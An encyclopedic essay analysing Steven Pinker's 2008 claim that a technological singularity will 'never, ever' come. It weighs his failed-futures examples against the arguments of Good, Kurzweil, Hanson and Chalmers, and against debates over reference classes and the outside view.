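# Steven Pinker's jetpack argument against the technological singularity

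## What Pinker said in 2008, and the case for it

The jetpack argument is an argument against the technological singularity, a supposed point at which machines smarter than people make technological change radically faster and hard to predict. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made it in June 2008, in a short statement for *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. He said a singularity would come "never, ever", and pointed to jet-pack commuting, domed cities and other imagined futures that had not arrived.

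### Three ideas under one name

By 2008, three writers had largely defined the idea of a technological singularity, though they meant slightly different things by it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a still better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

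The word "singularity" spread with Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay that quotes Good at length. Vinge taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, and he cared most about how smarter-than-human minds would limit prediction. Once they exist, he argued, "our models must be discarded". He thought they could come from computers or large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

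In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted smoother progress. He argued that information technology doubles in power about every year, which makes a thousandfold gain in ten years and a billionfold gain in thirty. He estimated that the brain performs about 10 quadrillion calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by 2020. He predicted human-level machine intelligence by the end of the 2020s and the singularity in 2045, when progress would become too fast for unaided human minds to follow.

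Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, sorted these views into three schools in a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good). Evidence that technology in general has slowed down would seriously weaken Kurzweil's view but barely affect Good's, which requires only one machine of the right kind.

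The dispute over Pinker's remark uses terms from the study of forecasting. A reference class is the group of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one, and the base rate is the share of those cases that turned out a given way. Taking the outside view means forecasting from that record, while taking the inside view means forecasting from the causes and details of the case at hand. The discussion site LessWrong gives an example in *inside outside view* of someone who can do a fifth of a project each day and so expects to finish in five days. If all her earlier projects ended just before the deadline, and this deadline is thirty days off, the outside view gives an estimate of thirty days.

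Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, attributed overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view, in which people treat their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Daniel Kahneman later told McKinsey Quarterly that the outside view will show roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen". He also thought details could matter. For example, the best first guess at an unknown woman's height is the average for her city, but anyone who then learns that her son plays centre for his school basketball team should raise that guess.

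### The remark in *IEEE Spectrum*

Pinker's statement appeared in a special report, Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008), to which about a dozen scientists, engineers and investors contributed. Glenn Zorpette's introduction described the singularity much as Good had. In this account, engineers build a computer of greater-than-human intelligence, and its successors then improve from one generation to the next in weeks or days. One feature, "Tech Luminaries Address Singularity", collected short answers from well-known people. Pinker also predicted that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would hold for ten more years. That is five doublings, or 32 times as many transistors, so his "never, ever" did not depend on hardware progress ending soon.

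His four-sentence comment begins, "There is not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity." He argued that being able to visualize a future is not evidence "that it is likely or even possible". He listed five "staples of futuristic fantasies" from his childhood that had never arrived: domed cities, jet-pack commuting, underwater cities, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered automobiles. He ended by saying that computer processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

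Pinker's list does not include flying cars, the shorthand that later writers prefer. In the sceptical blog post *Is the singularity right around the corner?* (2019), for example, SelfAwarePatterns asks where the flying car is.

Several other contributors also said no. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing, said a runaway growth of intelligence would never happen. He argued that exponential growth uses up resources exponentially, and that resources are always limited. Yet he expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, and thought it might happen quickly. Pinker's comment did not address how capable AI would become short of a singularity. Gordon Moore, for whom Moore's law is named, called himself a sceptic and added, "I don't know why I feel that way." Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist, doubted that a singularity would come in the next couple of centuries.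 Among these sceptics, only Pinker based his case on earlier predictions that had failed.

### "Never" and "not shown"

The comment contains three separate claims, and they do not bear equal weight.

Pinker's point about imagination is true but supports very little. If people expected a singularity only because they could picture one, his point would remove their reason for expecting it. It would not be a reason to expect the opposite, because people can also picture things that do happen. At most, it follows that believers had not shown that a singularity was coming. Whether even that conclusion was fair in 2008 depends on whether they had offered more than a picture, and Good, Vinge and Kurzweil had each offered an argument, whatever its quality.

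Pinker's line about pixie dust also supports only the conclusion "not shown", but it did address reasoning that singularity proponents relied on. Vinge had based his dates largely on the trend in hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's reasoning, finds that the 2045 date comes largely from extrapolated hardware and a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society. Kurzweil did have a plan for the software. He argued that brain scanning was getting sharper every year and that by the mid-2020s it would yield working models of the whole brain, which programmers could borrow from.

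Other contributors to the *Spectrum* report thought the remaining work was much harder than that. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT who expected human-like machines eventually, wrote that faster computers had made many problems easier but that the field still needed "fundamental breakthroughs". His test was whether a machine could recognise objects like a two-year-old, talk like a four-year-old, use its hands like a six-year-old and understand other people like an eight-year-old. He wrote that this might take ten years or a hundred. The neurobiologist Steven Rose suspected that brains also compute at scales below the single neuron, which would put their computing power far above Kurzweil's figure.

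These are good reasons to distrust a date extrapolated from hardware trends. To conclude "never", Pinker would also have needed the premise that no program on any computer could do the job, and he did not state one. Good did not mention processing power in his argument.

The failed futures count as evidence against a singularity, whereas the other two claims only remove evidence for one. If people have predicted many marvels and few have arrived, the next one probably will not arrive either, and a long enough record of similar enough cases can bring its probability close to zero. Five cases are far too few for that. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success after *n* failures and no successes at 1/(*n* + 2), for someone who began with no opinion about the rate. This gives one in seven after five failures and about one in a hundred after a hundred. The formula assumes that nobody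 chose the cases because they had failed, but Pinker chose his for that reason. One in seven is therefore not a valid estimate, and it shows only that five straight failures would be weak evidence even in a fair sample.

### A stronger case from the record

A defender of Pinker can do better than the five examples.

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to picture and believe, but less probable, since all the details have to come true together. Suppose that a singularity requires five developments, and that each has an 80 per cent chance once the ones before it have happened. The chance of all five is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. Kurzweil's account requires at least that many: hardware keeps doubling, scanning yields a model of the brain, programmers turn the model into human-level software, the software improves its own design, and the improvements keep coming faster.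 A reader who follows such an account step by step is taking the inside view, and will tend to be too confident.

The burden of proof also lies with whoever predicts a break with history. Kurzweil predicted that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years' worth of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000. In a question-and-answer page for the book, he addressed the kind of objection Pinker makes. He granted that many old predictions look ridiculous, but replied that earlier futurists had lacked a sound theory of how technology evolves, while he had been using his to make accurate predictions for over twenty years. That is a fair answer if his record bears it out, but a sceptic will want to check the record first, because a forecaster's faith in his own theory doesn't show that it works.

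The argument can also draw on past forecasts of thinking machines, which are a much closer comparison than jetpacks. Good's deadline had passed by 2008. Vinge repeated a jibe by the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and he gave exact dates so that nobody could accuse him of continually pushing the date back. This version of the argument avoids the objection that a computer program has little in common with a domed city. Its weakness is that a missed date is stronger evidence that the forecaster was unreliable than that the machine can't be built.

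In a 2005 mailing-list exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one participant suggested using the widest reference class, made up of every case in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing resembled it. He proposed counting how many of those events happened and how long they took. Unlike Pinker's list, this count would include successes as well as failures. Another participant replied that when no reference class is obvious, a forecaster cannot make one up and call the result an outside view.

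In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* (2010), a LessWrong contributor who signed as "taw" grouped belief in the singularity with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. Taw did not count cases, but called the class huge and said it had a "consistent 0% success rate". Taw gave the same rate for beliefs in nearly omnipotent beings, and a only slightly higher one for predictions that rest on technology "which isn't even remotely here". Readers could accept a very low probability, taw wrote, or name a convincing class in which the singularity looks likely, or explain in what sort of case the outside view fails. The post is about the singularity in general and does not discuss Pinker, but it supplies a class large enough to bring the odds close to "never", which his list does not.

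It supplies no tally, though, and the zero is taw's impression. When questioned, taw conceded that highly unusual things do happen, but said people rarely manage to predict them, citing the fall of the Soviet Union. He or she also conceded that forecasters must leave more room for something unprecedented when the reference class is smaller.

A commenter called Roko offered an explanation of why old prophecies might be evidence about computers. He argued that cases that look alike tend also to share hidden features, which determine how things turn out. In taw's class, the obvious candidate is wishful thinking. John Horgan made that diagnosis in the *Spectrum* report, calling the singularity a religious vision and "the rapture for nerds". If Horgan was right about how believers reached their belief, taw's grouping is fair, but wishful thinking may be missing if some of them reached it through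 an argument like Good's.

Another commenter, Larks, may have made the best version of the argument. Since 1800, Larks wrote, people have repeatedly expected growth to halt, over coal in the 1890s and over food in the 1960s, and anyone who ignored the details and forecast another 2 or 3 per cent a year would have been right. The long-run trends continued even after aeroplanes and nuclear weapons arrived. This version doesn't depend on any invention having failed, because a singularity is by definition a break in the trend, and two centuries of startling inventions had not produced one.

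Even so, reasoning of this sort tends to end in a modest probability. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, a survey of the burden-of-proof question, reports one estimate based only on how long people have tried to build transformative AI, how many researchers and how much computation they have put into it, and their lack of success so far. The central figures are 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. Transformative AI is a lower bar than a singularity, but these figures are well above zero even though the method ignores nearly all technical detail.

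### Billions of judgments

About six months after the *Spectrum* piece, the website Edge asked its contributors what would change everything. Pinker (2009), in *If You Insist*, again opened with failed predictions of domed cities, nuclear-powered cars and meat grown in dishes, though companies have since put such meat on sale. This time he also argued that such forecasts fail because a technology's effects depend on both what the gadget does and "billions of people's judgments" of its costs and benefits. For example, an internet refrigerator may work well, but few people want to call a help line to debug it.

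Pinker's 2008 remark doesn't include the mechanism behind such failures. Even after engineers show that a technology is possible, the public can reject it because it is expensive, dangerous or a nuisance. A forecaster who looks only at the engineering will then overestimate how much the world changes. Jim Fruchterman, who founded the technology charity Benetech, similarly said in the *Spectrum* feature that futurists are much better at predicting simple measures such as Moore's law than changes in human society and experience. He still found the singularity plausible.

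How far the mechanism applies depends on which version of the singularity is meant. Kurzweil promised nanorobots in the bloodstream and an intimate merger of people with machines, which a great many people would have to accept. In Good's version, each machine is used mainly to design the next one, so a single laboratory that wanted better designs could keep the process going without a mass market, at least for a while.

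Pinker's 2009 answer is also hard to reconcile with "never, ever". He noted that the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* had suspended animation and missions to Jupiter but no laptops or word processing, and that its women were secretaries, receptionists and flight attendants. Few people in 1968 foresaw the feminist revolution of the next decade. Futurists therefore miss real changes as well as predicting ones that never come. Pinker concluded that he had "little faith in anyone's ability to predict what will change everything". That view gives him good grounds to dismiss Kurzweil's prediction of 2045, but it also counts against a flat "never", which is itself a long-range prediction.

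### Where progress had stalled

Pinker took the pace of change for granted, but two other singularity sceptics of the period questioned it.

In the same special report, the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann denied in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that technological progress was accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer, and during her lifetime child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point mainly to information technology and the birth-control pill from his own lifetime. He argued that the famous chart of productivity rising sharply after 1750 records the spread of an economic system built on growth, and that growth is not the same as invention.

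Nordmann's second complaint was about extrapolation. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts extended the trend and predicted that by 2020 the brain would communicate with computers as fast as speech. Nordmann replied that if the trend continued further, the computer would transmit our thoughts before we think them. The curve leaves out the real bottleneck, the great concentration a person needs to send each bit. Moore's law held up partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to meet it, so it gives no reason to expect the same curve in other fields.

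The point about extrapolation is sounder than the comparison with the grandmother. Vinge, replying in the same issue, conceded that using trends for outright forecasting "is asking for embarrassment", and claimed only that some trends raise the possibility of a singularity. The comparison with the grandmother depends heavily on who lists the changes. One reader commented under the article that he had at first agreed with Nordmann, but changed his mind as he listed what was different since about 1957.

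The Australian economist John Quiggin drew the contrast between fields more carefully in a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, reposted on the blog Crooked Timber as *Singularity review repost* (2012). Outside computing, he wrote, the pace of change had "slowed to a crawl". His copy of the book had taken six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship, while anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes. He added that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, in many cases travelling more slowly, and that a haircut took as long as it had a century before.

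Quiggin thought the appeal to Moore's law was the only part of Kurzweil's case worth taking seriously, and he asked what a thousandfold gain in computing over twenty years would do to the economy. Computers might do much the same jobs as before at almost no cost, in which case they would contribute less and less to growth. Or digital methods might spread from one industry to another and make each progress as fast as the computer industry. By his account, this had already happened in communications, where the rate of technical progress rose from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990.

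Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, roughly the percentage by which people buy more of it when its price falls by 1 per cent. Spending on computation varies with its price raised to the power of one minus the elasticity. If the price halves ten times, falling by a factor of 1,024, spending rises fourfold with an elasticity of 1.2, drops to a quarter with 0.8, and stays the same at exactly 1. Small differences in elasticity therefore separate a stagnant economy from one that grows faster than any seen before. Quiggin guessed in 2005 that the true figure was a little above one. He also noted that it might stay close to one because, in problems like weather forecasting, steady improvement takes exponentially more computing.

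In 2012 a commenter, JW Mason, thought the question had been answered. He pointed out that the dollar value of the American stock of computers grew by only 3 per cent between 2001 and 2011, while the official index of its quantity rose by 133 per cent, and that nearly all of the rise in the index was an adjustment for better quality. His figures end well before the boom in AI spending.

Quiggin was "unconvinced that the Singularity is near" but would not rule out an economic transformation driven by computing, and he thought even a small chance of one was worth planning for. His verdict was much milder than Pinker's. In October 2026 he republished the review as *The Singularity has been postponed*, after a new debate about AI and growth reminded him that he had already sketched the analysis. He told readers that the part about demand elasticity was what mattered now. The new subtitle, "Like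 fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", is closer to Pinker's manner, with fusion in place of the jetpack. The elasticity argument does not depend on that comparison and can support either conclusion.

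## The case against judging AI by jetpacks

Few critics have answered Pinker's 2008 comment by name. Most objections come from people who were arguing with someone else or making their own case for a singularity, so these objections need some adapting before they apply to him. Only the complaint about the choice of examples applies to him without changes.

### What five failures can show

Pinker picked his examples from the failures, so we can't tell from his list how often imagined technologies arrive. Suppose futurists in his childhood imagined 100 technologies and 80 have since arrived. He could still fill his list of five from the 20 failures, and he could have written the same list if only 20 had arrived.

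Five technologies drawn at random would be much more informative. If 80 of the 100 had arrived, all five would be failures in about one draw in 4,900, compared with about one in three if only 20 had arrived. Five failures would then be good evidence that most imagined technologies fail, though not that all of them do.

For such a fair sample, Laplace's rule gives a chance of one in seven, or about 14 per cent. After *k* successes in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). It assumes a uniform prior, meaning that before looking at any case the forecaster treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Each failure then shifts belief towards the lower rates.

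A sceptic can reasonably reject that prior. With no cases, the rule gives one half, and hardly anyone thinks half of all imagined technologies will be built. A forecaster might start out believing that one in 100 arrives, and hold that belief as firmly as if it came from 100 past cases. After five failures, the estimate would be 1/105, or just under 1 per cent. This is much closer to Pinker's tone, but the forecaster was almost as pessimistic before seeing Pinker's list, which lowered the estimate by about a twentieth of a percentage point. No number of failures would bring the estimate to zero unless it started at zero.

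Pinker's best reply is that he was refuting the idea that a future is likely because people can visualize it, not estimating how often imagined futures arrive. For that purpose, he can fairly pick only counterexamples. That is correct, but it shows only that the singularity hasn't been shown to be likely, not that it will never happen. He could also say that he chose his examples for their fame, since he called them "staples". But crewed Moon landings were also a staple of his childhood, and the first one took place when he was fourteen.

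### Farming and industry as the comparison

Robin Hanson's *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), which appeared in the same *Spectrum* special report, uses a very different reference class. It compares the arrival of human-level machines with the beginnings of farming and industry.

Hanson, an economist, accepts part of the sceptic's case. He notes that world economic growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003 and that no single technology changed it much. He thinks this is normal because a complex device or economy has so many parts that even a spectacular improvement in one does little for the whole. The LessWrong commenter Larks made nearly the same observation about the period since 1800. But Hanson also looks much further back, where he finds two breaks in the trend.

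By his estimates, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering. Farmers then doubled their numbers about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. After the Industrial Revolution, world output doubled about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as the farming rate. If the next transition brings a similar speed-up, of between 60 and 250 times, output will double every three weeks to three months. (The article gives "somewhere from a week to a month", which is faster than its own ratios imply.) Even doubling every three months, the economy would grow sixteenfold in a year.

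That division assumes that another transition will come, that its size will fall in the range of the last two, and that a count of foragers and a measure of economic output track the same thing. It also relies on only two ratios, which is a tiny sample. The series contains no evidence that machines would cause the next transition, so Hanson makes a separate argument about what could speed up a whole economy. Radical nanotechnology would not be enough, he says, because it would mainly cut the cost of manufacturing capital, which is under 10 per cent of American output. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for human labour would affect almost everything. He expected that substitute to be a computer emulation of a human brain, which might cost billions of dollars for the first copy and perhaps thousands for the millionth. On this account the machines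 don't have to become smarter than people, so Hanson's singularity can happen without Good's intelligence explosion.

A defender of Pinker can argue that the selection objection also applies to Hanson, who picked farming and industry for their large effects, just as Pinker picked jetpacks for their lack of effect. Farming and industry are also not examples of a forecast that came true, since no forager predicted farming.

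The choice of unit matters as much as the choice of events. Two transitions in about two million years is one per million years, which puts the chance of another in any given century at about 1 in 10,000. But Hanson measures time in doublings of the economy, and he counts nine in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era. Two transitions in 26 doublings is one in 13, and a century now contains six or seven doublings, so the chance of a transition within a century is about 40 per cent. Hanson prefers doublings because a bigger economy lets people explore more innovations. But this is a theory of how growth works, so anyone who relies on it is already taking the inside view.

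### Premises in place of a picture

Pinker's complaint was that believers had a mental picture and no evidence. Good had already offered an argument, and in 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set it out in numbered steps, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say where it went wrong. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

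1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or active prevention.

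For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that a working emulation would count as AI. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. He later gave this second argument less weight. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, he accepted that it faces a problem raised by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. They argued that any being who asks how often evolution produces intelligence will live in a place where it did, however rarely that happens.

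The second premise depends on someone producing AI by an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve. Learning algorithms probably qualify, but brain emulation may not, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. Brain emulation is the route that best supports the first premise, but it supports the second least, so Chalmers has to add that emulations would probably help researchers find an extendible method.

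The third premise is Good's, and Chalmers thinks it is the most promising one to attack. This premise is that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If returns diminish instead, so that a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that shrinking steps would reach a limit. Chalmers answered that he defines each generation as smarter than the last by at least a fixed amount, which rules out shrinking steps. He admitted that a critic can still doubt whether the next such generation will exist.

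In his comment, Pinker does not deny any of the three premises. His remark about pixie dust comes closest, but Chalmers agreed with it, writing in 2010 that software was the main bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The remark does count against a different idea, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion. If computing speed doubles every two years of design work, and the designers are computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The infinite series would finish within four years. Chalmers treats this as logically separate from an intelligence explosion, and notes that physics would stop it short of infinity.

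Pinker could hardly deny the first premise on principle, since his book *How the Mind Works* (1997) argues that thinking is a kind of computation. He could say that AI will take longer than centuries, but that isn't "never". He would do better to deny the third premise. To conclude "never, ever" from that, he would need to show that returns diminish too fast for every kind of machine, because Chalmers needs only one kind for which they don't. That depends on how intelligence scales, and what happened to the jetpack is not evidence about that.

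Pinker's best option is to accept Chalmers's premises and appeal to the defeaters. The public refusal that Pinker described in 2009 is a defeater in Chalmers's sense, and Chalmers says that nothing internal to AI can rule defeaters out. A reader could therefore accept Chalmers's whole argument and still think a singularity unlikely. But to say that it will never happen, Pinker would need the lack of interest or the prevention to hold everywhere and permanently.

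Chalmers took the record of failed AI forecasts into account. He wrote that many of them had been reasonable at the time, so their failure should change our beliefs "in significant ways". He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but put its chance of arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half. The failures made him expect human-level AI later, which is about as much as missed dates can justify.

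Critics do not always name the premise they reject, even when asked. By Chalmers's count, seven of the 26 commentaries were wholeheartedly sceptical, and only three of those engaged with the argument in detail.

A psychologist might also object that intelligence isn't a single quantity that a machine can have more of. Chalmers has a version of his argument that doesn't assume that it is. It needs one ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and another that people care about and that rises with it. He thinks the link is plausible for the capacity to do science and less so for the capacity to be happy. In Zorpette and Horgan's report, Jim Fruchterman similarly distinguished simple measures from social change. A forecast that machines will get better at programming is fairly close to a simple measure, but much of what Kurzweil wrote about the singularity predicts what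 life will be like afterwards, which futurists usually get wrong.

### Why there are no flying cars

Another objection is that each failed prediction failed for particular reasons, and a forecaster should ask whether those reasons apply to software. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist and engineer, gives the most relevant account of those reasons in *Where Is My Flying Car?*. He thinks the underwater cities and nuclear-powered cars on Pinker's list are possible too.

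He argues that there is "no technological or economic reason" for the lack of flying cars. By 1933, he writes, Pitcairn Aviation had built an autogyro that could land vertically, fold its rotor blades, drive on the street and park in a garage. He bought an aeroplane and a gyroplane and learned to fly both to find out how hard it was. He concluded that a substantial fraction of people could do it. He admits that air traffic control would need a complete redesign, since the United States has about 200,000 aeroplanes and close to 300 million cars.

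Hall's explanation for the failure starts with energy. Until the 1970s the energy available to each American grew by about 2 per cent a year, and the futurists of the 1950s and 1960s assumed that this would continue. Growth then stopped, but another fifty years at that rate would have given each person about 2.7 times as much energy. *Your Book Review*, an entry in a contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises Hall as arguing that energy use stalled because excessive regulation, which came from "green fundamentalism", kept the country from switching to nuclear power. Hall also blames lawsuits and the centralised funding of research.

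Reviewers accept some steps of Hall's argument and not others. In *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars*, the Roots of Progress reviewer came to agree that flying cars would be useful, mainly for trips that people now don't bother to take, because doubling the distance someone can travel in an hour quadruples the area within reach. The reviewer doubts Hall's explanation of the cultural change, that prosperous people went looking for a cause, because it doesn't explain why they campaigned against technology instead of taking up invention or art. The review also includes a correction from the economics writer Noah Smith. Hall had claimed that the American economy would be twice its size without the legal costs that consume about 2 per cent of output, but saving 2 per cent of output each year is not the same as growing 2 per cent faster, and the saving need not compound.

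In his 2020 review, Jake Seliger goes further and suggests that the best answer to the question in Hall's title is that flying is hard, uses a lot of energy and "has catastrophic outcomes when done wrong". People already drive badly on roads, where they only have to steer in two dimensions. If Seliger is right, much of the regulation Hall complains about is a response to real danger, and the flying car is a good example of the kind of technology Pinker described in 2009, one that engineers could build but the public had sound reasons to refuse.

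On either account, most of these obstacles are weaker for software. Hall says that when energy use stopped growing, money and talent moved into fields such as computing, where energy was not a major factor, and those fields sped up. A program can fail in a laboratory without the physical damage of an aircraft crash, and a second copy costs far less than the first. Demand also differs, because a flying car competes with an ordinary car, while a machine that can do most jobs competes for the two thirds of income that now goes to wages. Hanson thought the wealth on offer would create a huge black market in any country that banned such machines, unless enforcement were global and draconian.

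The difference is one of degree, though. Large AI systems run in data centres, which need land, planning permission and a great deal of electricity, and governments can regulate software when they want to. Pinker also has a more general reply. Enthusiasts in 1960, encouraged by aviation's progress since the Wright brothers, could have found an answer to every known obstacle to flying cars. They missed an obstacle that nobody had listed. Even if the jetpack's problems don't apply to AI, AI may have problems of its own. Past failures are a reason to expect some, but not to expect them to last for ever. Hall would add that the failures followed a pattern, with energy-hungry technologies stalling while computing advanced rapidly, but he found that pattern after the results were known.

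### Reference class tennis

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether human-level AI will transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and only secondarily about the technology. This describes the disagreement between Pinker and Hanson well, but it fits Chalmers less well, because whether better designers can keep producing better designers is a question about the technology.

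Yudkowsky had complained about such disputes in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), a reply to taw's post and to a blog post in which Hanson set out his growth eras. Yudkowsky doesn't mention Pinker there.

Yudkowsky begins with the experiments behind the outside view's good reputation. In one, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days early but finished one day early, as they said they had with previous essays. Yudkowsky argues that asking "When did I finish last time?" works here because there are many past cases and the new one is as similar to them as they are to each other.

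No one has yet observed a self-improving AI, so each side picks the comparison that suits it. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". Taw compares AI to failed apocalypses, and Hanson compares it to the arrival of farming. If he had to choose, Yudkowsky would pick the origin of life and the point at which human design overtook evolution, and would conclude that people who expect things to go on as before end up looking far too conservative. Whoever turned out to be right could say afterwards that AI had resembled their class all along. He would rather reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions.

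Pinker's examples fail this test badly. Domed cities and nuclear cars are quite unlike each other, and a program that writes better programs is much less like either. But Hanson's class and Yudkowsky's own fail too, and a forecaster who discards all three has only causal reasoning left, which the enthusiasts of 1960 got wrong.

Hanson pressed that point in the comments under the post. He denied trying to end the argument, and said that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Outside views tend to use surface features whose value people already know, while inside views use deeper concepts and longer chains of inference. He asked Yudkowsky to consider how well earlier thinkers had done with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". Another commenter added that Hanson could reasonably expect a certain kind of evidence to be poor and still be willing to hear it. Hanson's argument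 defends Pinker better than the jetpack comparison does, because it judges a way of reasoning by its record and doesn't depend on AI being similar to jetpacks.

Eleven years later, in *Taboo "Outside View"*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) proposed giving up the vocabulary altogether. He wrote that "outside view" originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but by his rough impression only about a fifth of its uses still involved one. People also applied it to extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias by intuition, and the "anti-weirdness heuristic", the feeling that something sounds too much like science fiction. He thought each of these had its uses, but he objected that people justified them with experiments on something else, and he asked people to name the method they were using. In his scheme, an analogy is a reference class with lower standards,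 in which the sample can be small and the similarities weak.

One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post replied that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", and that remembering to take the outside view had often improved the reviewer's own judgment. This reviewer would keep the term and ask speakers what they mean by it. Another reader defended the term as a name for reasoning from patterns rather than from mechanisms, without implying that either is better. Kokotajlo found the reviewer's milder proposal sensible but stood by his own.

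Pinker reasoned from a pattern under any of these definitions, and in Kokotajlo's terms he used an analogy. To turn the analogy into a reference class, someone would have to list what the futurists of a given period predicted before checking which predictions came true.

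## How often imagined technologies have arrived

Pinker's examples haven't all failed in the same way. A technology may be impossible, it may attract few customers once engineers build it, or it may take longer than expected. Only impossibility would justify saying that a technology will never arrive. Nobody has shown any of the five technologies on his 2008 list to be impossible, and two of them existed in some form before he was ten.

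### Pinker's examples in late 2026

| Technology | What exists | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Domed cities | Only plans, such as Buckminster Fuller's 1960 proposal for a dome 3 km wide over midtown Manhattan | Not built |
| Jet-pack commuting | A test pilot flew Bell's rocket belt for 13 seconds in 1961; companies now sell jet suits that fly for a few minutes | Built, not adopted |
| Underwater cities | Two of Jacques Cousteau's divers lived under the sea for a week in 1962; the Aquarius laboratory off Florida houses six people | Built only as small habitats |
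| Mile-high buildings (1,609 m) | The Burj Khalifa in Dubai, open since 2010, is 828 m tall | Late |
| Nuclear-powered cars | Ford's Nucleon of 1958, a scale model with no reactor | Not built |
| Flying cars (not on Pinker's list) | American regulators certified the Aerocar, a car with detachable wings, in 1956, but only about six were ever made | Built, not adopted |

Domed cities and nuclear cars are the clearest failures. In 1972 developers abandoned Seward's Success, a domed town for 40,000 people in Alaska, after delays to the oil pipeline that was supposed to bring in business. Dubai's ruler announced a domed district in 2014, but planners had dropped the dome by 2016. The obstacle in both cases was financial rather than physical. The nuclear car has a harder problem, since the shielding that protects a submarine's crew from its reactor would be far too heavy for a car. Buildings, however,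 have grown steadily taller. The tallest in Pinker's early childhood was the Empire State Building, at 381 metres to the roof. The Burj Khalifa is more than twice that height, and a building twice as tall again would be over a mile high.

*Futuristic Physicists?*, a Do the Math survey from the early 2010s, asked physicists at leading American universities when various imagined technologies would probably arrive. Among faculty, 64 per cent thought jetpacks would probably never be practical daily transport, and 60 per cent thought personal flying machines would probably never replace cars. Only 10 per cent thought the same of robots that could converse intelligently and do housework, which the median respondent expected within 500 years. Physicists are not experts on AI, but they know a good deal about physical limits, and most of them did not think robots and jetpacks faced the same ones.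 *Futuristic Physicists?* still raised the possibility that robots were "the new jetpack", because they were so disappointing at the time.

Today's main successor to the flying car is the electric air taxi, which takes off vertically and does not drive on roads. Nobody bought a ticket for one in 2026, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), and none has type certification, the American regulator's approval of an aircraft's design. Uber's air taxi division originally expected to start services in 2023. Joby Aviation, which bought the division in 2021, aimed for 2024, and manufacturers later moved their targets to 2025 and 2026. AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) reports the latest date, 2027. Electric aircraft flew useful missions in about a dozen states in 2026. Two relayed a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore, but both were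 aeroplanes that need a runway.

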